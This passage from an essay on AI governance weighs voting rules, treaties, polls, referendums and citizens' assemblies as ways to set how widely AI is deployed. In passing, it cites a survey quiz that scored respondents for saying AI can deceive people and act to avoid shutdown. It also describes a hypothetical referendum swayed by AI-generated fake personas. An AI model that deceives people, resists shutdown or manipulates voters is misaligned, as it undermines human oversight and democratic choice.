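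| How each country votes | Error when treating countries as single agents | Error when assuming no change | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95% |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 89% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | None (9% worse) |

The single-agent model succeeded under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting because that mechanism maximises the sum of the citizens' benefits. Adding up benefit formulas of this kind gives a formula of the same kind, so the country behaves like one large citizen. Under median voting, the outcome depends on the citizen in the middle, and a change in preferences can put someone else there, which makes the approximation a little worse. The model failed under a random dictator, where the country follows one citizen drawn by lot.

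These figures measure how predictable a country is, not how well it serves its people. A country in which the same person always decided would fit the single-agent model perfectly, even if everyone else suffered. The simulation does not involve AI, and Jørgensen and colleagues call it a proof of concept that puts simplicity before realism. It offers treaty designers the narrow but useful lesson that other governments can plan around a country whose position changes predictably with its citizens' wishes.

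Even governments that represent their own citizens faithfully can produce a result that most people oppose. Suppose three countries have three citizens each. In two of them, one citizen wants deployment level 0 and two want level 6. In the third, everyone wants level 0. If each government reports its median citizen's wish, the reports are 6, 6 and 0, so the median report is 6. Yet five of the nine citizens wanted level 0. Giving more votes to larger countries wouldn't help here, because all three are the same size.

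### Agreements without a decision rule

Governments weren't yet choosing between such rules in the international agreements of late 2026. On 9 November, six countries and ten AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The companies included OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, although the American treasury secretary attended the meeting.

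The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) recognises that the risks of frontier models are global and that no state, company or international organisation can manage them alone. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the signatories promised early warnings of serious incidents and a common framework for evaluating models. Developers also promised to create ways of shutting their systems down. The signatories agreed to study a specific mechanism for international cooperation but did not commit to creating one.

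*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA objected to the call's lack of enforcement. Besides penalties, the call lacks rules for shutting down a model. If a shared evaluation showed that a model was dangerous, the signatories would still need to know who can order a shutdown, how many votes that takes, and whether the model keeps running while they argue. Without such rules, the developer and its own government decide, as they did before.

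The call has since gained support. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that later that month President Emmanuel Macron of France said its signatories included 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. He also argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in a market. That would pressure developers that stay outside, but it wouldn't give the members a way to settle disputes with each other.

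At the same summit in Barbados, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to create, by next year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. He, too, left the voting rule open. Governments can't settle that rule just by voting, because a treaty binds only those that join it. Every government whose participation is essential therefore has a veto over the rule.

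Intelsat's founders took two years to agree on voting rules, even though they were a small group of allies and left the hardest questions to a later treaty. Forethought suggests that governments also start with temporary arrangements for AI and replace them with permanent ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Temporary rules are easier to accept, but they are riskier for AI than they were for satellites. Intelsat's founders could renegotiate control of the network after it was running, whereas governments may have to make their most important and least reversible decisions about AI while the temporary rules are still in force.

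## Asking the public

Governments that each follow their median citizen can still choose a level of deployment that most people oppose. Citizens could instead take part in the decision directly, and organisers already use several methods to ask them about AI.

| Method | What people report | How organisers combine the answers | Does the result bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | Answers to fixed questions | They publish percentages, weighted to match the population | No |
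| Referendum | A vote for or against a proposal | They count every vote | Often, but only in the area that voted |
| Citizens' assembly | Recommendations that a small random sample writes after hearing evidence | Members discuss drafts and vote on them | Seldom |
| Deliberative poll | Private answers before and after a discussion | They compare the two sets of answers | No |
| Online opinion map | Short statements, and votes on other people's statements | Software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that are popular in every group | Seldom |

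Most of these methods ask people to choose between a few policies rather than name their ideal level of deployment. This gives whoever decides which policies to offer a great deal of influence.

### What polls find

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Respondents read a description of AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task, and rated reasons for and against building it. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% said it should never be developed, and 34% said it should be developed only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe.

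The polling firm, Bryson Gillette, describes these 64% as "not bought in" in its own report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Another 16% were "bought in", meaning they wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. A further 16% were ambiguous.

Other surveys measure how much risk people would accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

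The question about delay separates values from evidence, because the organisers supply the risk estimates and respondents say only how much delay they would accept to reduce the risk. People who accept ten years of delay to remove 4.5 percentage points of risk must think a catastrophe is at least 10/0.045, or about 220, times as bad as a year's delay. A designer needs this kind of information to decide how large a majority to require.

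But the respondents gave up nothing by saying yes, and people find small probabilities hard to weigh. Many might have given the same answer if the delay had cut the risk only from 5% to 4%, which would imply that a catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as a year's delay. Organisers could check this by giving different figures to different respondents.

### How the alternative changes the answer

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a polling organisation, asked 1,007 likely American voters to choose between pairs of policies (*AI Toplines*, 2026). One policy was a ban on building AI more powerful than today's until research had shown it to be safe. Another, "no regulation", would leave users responsible for any illegal activity. Under a third, "regulatory guardrails", developers would have to take safety measures against extreme risks such as bioweapons and AI that evades human control.

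| Choice offered | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Support for the ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to guardrails, though both questions described the ban almost identically. At least 42% of the voters therefore chose the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a smaller shift of the same kind for data centres. Support for a local ban was 57% when the alternative was data centres without AI rules, and 38% when it was data centres with guardrails.

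These answers are consistent. Guardrails lie between the other two policies and beat both, as the median should. The same thing happens in the five-party example, where level 1 beats level 10 by three votes to two but loses to level 4 by the same margin.

The first question also indicates how people in the middle rank the two extremes, which the median leaves out. If voters answered consistently, those who liked guardrails best and preferred the ban to no regulation made up about 42% of the sample, while those who liked guardrails best but preferred no regulation to the ban made up about 9%. Most people in the middle seem to think too much deployment is worse than too little, which is Weitzman's reason for requiring a larger majority.

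Changing the arguments in a survey question can affect responses much less than changing the alternative it offers. In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 58% when the question included no arguments, 61% with arguments in favour and 60% with arguments on both sides.

### What "public buy-in" would require

On 22 October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence (Bloomberg Government: *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Under their Statement on Superintelligence, reproduced in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the ban would stay until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. The signatories included the AI pioneers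 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety later put the number of signatures at over 50,000.

The statement doesn't define buy-in. To use it as a decision rule, someone would have to choose a majority, a question and an electorate.

The size of the majority required could decide the outcome even after scientists had agreed that superintelligence was safe. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 34% wanted that confirmation first. If all of them then accepted development, along with the 16% in favor and the 16% who were ambiguous, support would reach 66%, a clear majority but just short of two thirds and well short of three quarters. Under a three-quarters rule, the 30% who said "never" could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

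The choice of question matters at least as much. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Only 21% chose a similar ban when the alternative was guardrails. The two questions described slightly different kinds of AI, but the first also asked whether people agreed with a statement, without offering another policy.

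Campaigners can also read too much into an answer. Hardin quotes Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, as claiming that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The figure apparently covers everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible. But about 11% were content with normal business processes, which currently include a race, and others were unsure.

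The poll covered only the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. The statement does not specify a country. A worldwide vote would suit its subject better, since superintelligence would affect everyone, but no existing institution could hold one.

A British parliamentary committee has proposed something similar but left these questions open. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026) reports that in September the committee recommended prohibiting certain uses of AI and the development of very powerful systems, including superintelligence, with the details to follow a public consultation. Anyone can respond to a consultation, but no number of responses would oblige the government to change its mind.

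### Referendums on data centres

Referendums do have such a number, and American communities held them in November 2026 on data centres, which supply AI's computing power. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counts 41 measures and reports that at least 33 communities voted to keep data centres out. One Kansas measure banned the most water-intensive data centres for ten years, and only another public vote can reverse the ban.

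The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) is more cautious about what the votes mean. Twenty-one of the successful measures were in Ohio, and some only changed zoning rules or required approval for new sites. Voters may also have been thinking more about water, noise and electricity bills than about AI.

A referendum also hides people who have no strong view. Early in 2026, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. If the neutral group didn't vote and everyone else did, the opponents would win with 70% of the vote.

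These results bind the towns that voted, but they don't set the total amount of computing power. A company can build elsewhere, and the Cato Institute notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia. The votes therefore don't solve the free-driver problem.

### What deliberation adds

Polls and referendums record the opinions people already hold. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, read briefing material, discuss the issue in small groups, question experts and then answer the questionnaire again. A control group answers the questionnaire without taking part in the discussions, so organisers can separate the effect of deliberating from the effect of the news.

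Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberation held in October 2025. In it, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions in areas such as jobs, health care and housing. The national control group had 273 people and the Colorado control group had 67.

A forum the following month came closer to asking about the level of deployment. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that 503 people from the United States and India considered how much AI agents should do on their own. They supported agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for complex medical and financial ones. They accepted more autonomy if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's final approval. They could not have expressed that condition by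 voting on a single number.

Citizens' assemblies go further by asking members to write recommendations together. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that 40 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals, mainly about privacy, transparency and human control. According to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, in November 2026 about 150 people from all 27 EU countries gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on protecting democracy, which covered AI among other topics. The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work, but neither assembly set a limit on AI.

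An assembly of 40 is also too small to settle a close question. If 45% of the population wants a higher level, a random sample of 40 people would still contain a majority for it about 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a sample of 150 and 1% for 500. These figures assume that everyone invited takes part. The EPFL AI Center started from 7,000 random addresses, but people who agree to spend several days discussing AI may differ from those who decline.

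One argument for deliberation is that people share evidence, which helps when they disagree about facts. Deliberation may also bring their preferences among no access, partial access and full access to a capability closer to single-peaked, the condition that makes the median rule work.

| Ranking, best to worst | People before discussion | People after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| None, partial, full | 35 | 35 |
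| Partial, full, none | 33 | 33 |
| Full, none, partial | 32 | 12 |
| Full, partial, none | 0 | 20 |

Before the discussion, the rankings form a Condorcet cycle, so no option beats both of the others. The discussion leads 20 supporters of full access to rank partial access second. Partial access then beats both alternatives, although nobody's first choice has changed. The share of people whose rankings are single-peaked along the scale from none to full rises from 68% to 88%.

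In a 2013 article, Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean applied the same kind of measure, the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single scale, to real deliberative polls. They reported that this share rose after deliberation, although people didn't generally agree more on what to do. It rose more among those who seemed to have deliberated effectively and on issues that had received less public attention. The last finding suggests that deliberation may raise the share less for AI as the subject becomes more prominent, and 74% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey expected AI to become a more important political issue.

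### Accepting a decision one dislikes

Even when one option clearly wins, some people are disappointed. Political scientists call their willingness to accept the decision as legitimate "losers' consent." *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI tools could strengthen it.

They recruited 181 people in the United States and tested two tools. One was a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about a participant's life and views. The other was an on-screen map of the people interviewed. A language model had predicted how much each person supported a proposal, and participants could click on a person to hear recordings of their experiences. One group used both tools, one used neither, and the other two used one tool each. Everyone voted on three workplace proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour.

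Every participant lost every vote, because the researchers always announced the opposite of the participant's choice. They also selected the people on the map so that average support matched the announced result.

Participants who saw the map trusted the outcomes more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and understood the decisions better, by 0.77. They were also more willing to abide by the decisions, by 0.34, but this result was less certain (p = 0.06). The map had no clear effect on their support for the proposals. The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51, but did not significantly affect their trust.

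Using both tools was no better than using the map alone. Among people who had given an interview, the map increased trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so reacted more strongly to losing.

The experiment shows that a good explanation can help people accept losing, at least on workplace questions where nothing real was at stake. But the participants came to trust results that the researchers had invented, so a company that wanted the public to accept a high level of deployment could use the same kind of map to make a rigged decision look fair.

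### Consultation and transferred authority

Whether people trust a process is separate from how much power it gives them. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) offers a scale for measuring that power. Its Democracy Levels run from 0 to 5 and are unrelated to the level of deployment. The last column applies them to a company's decisions about releasing new models.

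| Democracy Level | The public's role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company decides alone |
| 1 | Advises when asked | The company consults an assembly and then decides |
| 2 | Decides by default | The company follows the assembly unless it uses a veto procedure set in advance |
| 3 | Decides | The company must follow the assembly |
| 4 | Decides whenever a set condition is met | Every model above a capability threshold goes to an assembly |
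| 5 | Also controls when and how such decisions happen | Public bodies can change the threshold and the procedure |

The 2025 forum on AI agents belongs at Level 1. Meta and its partners chose the subject, and Meta describes it as a way for companies to understand what people expect. Stanford FSI (2026) quotes a Meta vice president who hoped the forum would help companies develop products "responsive to public opinion". Neither account mentions any obligation for a company to change a product.

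Meta has given up more control to its Oversight Board, whose decisions on individual pieces of content it has to follow. Ovadya and colleagues put the board at Level 4 for those decisions but at Level 1 for its broader policy recommendations. They also rate it below Level 1 for how well it represents the public. Meta's forums are more representative but only give advice.

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes giving more authority to the public through a council of 100 randomly selected Americans. The council would choose three constitutions, documents that specify how a model should behave. To be eligible for federal contracts, companies would have to train their models to follow one of the three. This would give the public leverage without forcing any company to comply, but the council would not decide how widely companies deploy their models.

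A similar council could set a ceiling on capability for government suppliers. But if only one company accepted a binding public decision, its rivals could still deploy at a higher level, so even Level 5 control over one developer would not be enough to restrain a free driver.

### Objections

One objection is that most people know too little about AI to decide how far to deploy it. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what current systems can do, and only 24% scored in the top group. This group was the most cautious, with 79% considering possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers.

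This doesn't prove that knowledge makes people cautious. Respondents scored points on the test for saying that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so those who were already worried had an advantage. People who said they had advanced or expert knowledge tended to be less cautious, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development.

A better reply is that specialists can estimate how likely a catastrophe is at each level, leaving the public to decide how much risk is worth taking for which benefits. The Australian survey divided the work this way. Deliberation can help people understand the estimates, but it can't make the estimates accurate.

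Organisers can also steer the result through their choice of question, experts and briefing material. Companies can be organisers too. Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025), in *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*, report that OpenAI proposed its own ballot initiative on safety rules for companion chatbots. The initiative would have tightened standards, but a company that drafts a proposal also chooses which stricter versions to leave out.

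AI gives organised groups more ways to influence a vote. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* describes a hypothetical referendum in which invented mothers, soldiers and factory workers flood online forums with messages in perfect local dialect. The measure passes with 58% of the vote, and nobody can tell whether the result reflects what citizens wanted.

Random selection offers some protection, because organisers can invite real people at real addresses and check who turns up. Ovadya and colleagues also recommend that an outside organisation run the process instead of the company whose power is at stake. Organisers could guard against a loaded question by letting opponents write one of the options and giving different alternatives to different halves of the sample. If support for a ban fell from 63% to 21%, everyone could then see that the change in alternatives caused the drop.

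These safeguards take money and time. DemocracyNext, which promotes deliberative assemblies, says organisers have run more than 1,000 worldwide but acknowledges they are slow, expensive and hard to scale. A standing assembly would not have to be set up from scratch each time. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a recommendation that Britain create one for AI.

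The hardest objection to answer is that national processes leave out everyone abroad. Online tools can include people in other countries at low cost. The Collective Intelligence Project gathered views from 1,103 people in 69 countries and let them vote on one another's ideas. But no one has to follow the results, and the project says this wasn't a representative poll.

Governments could choose a global assembly by lot, but the most powerful ones would have reason to resist it. If 1,000 members reflected the world's population, about 40 would be American and about 350 would come from India and China. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% of Americans supported working with other countries on common safety standards and 26% opposed it, even though respondents were warned that foreign governments might gain influence over American companies. But agreeing to common standards is a much smaller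 step than letting an assembly that is 96% foreign decide how far to deploy AI.
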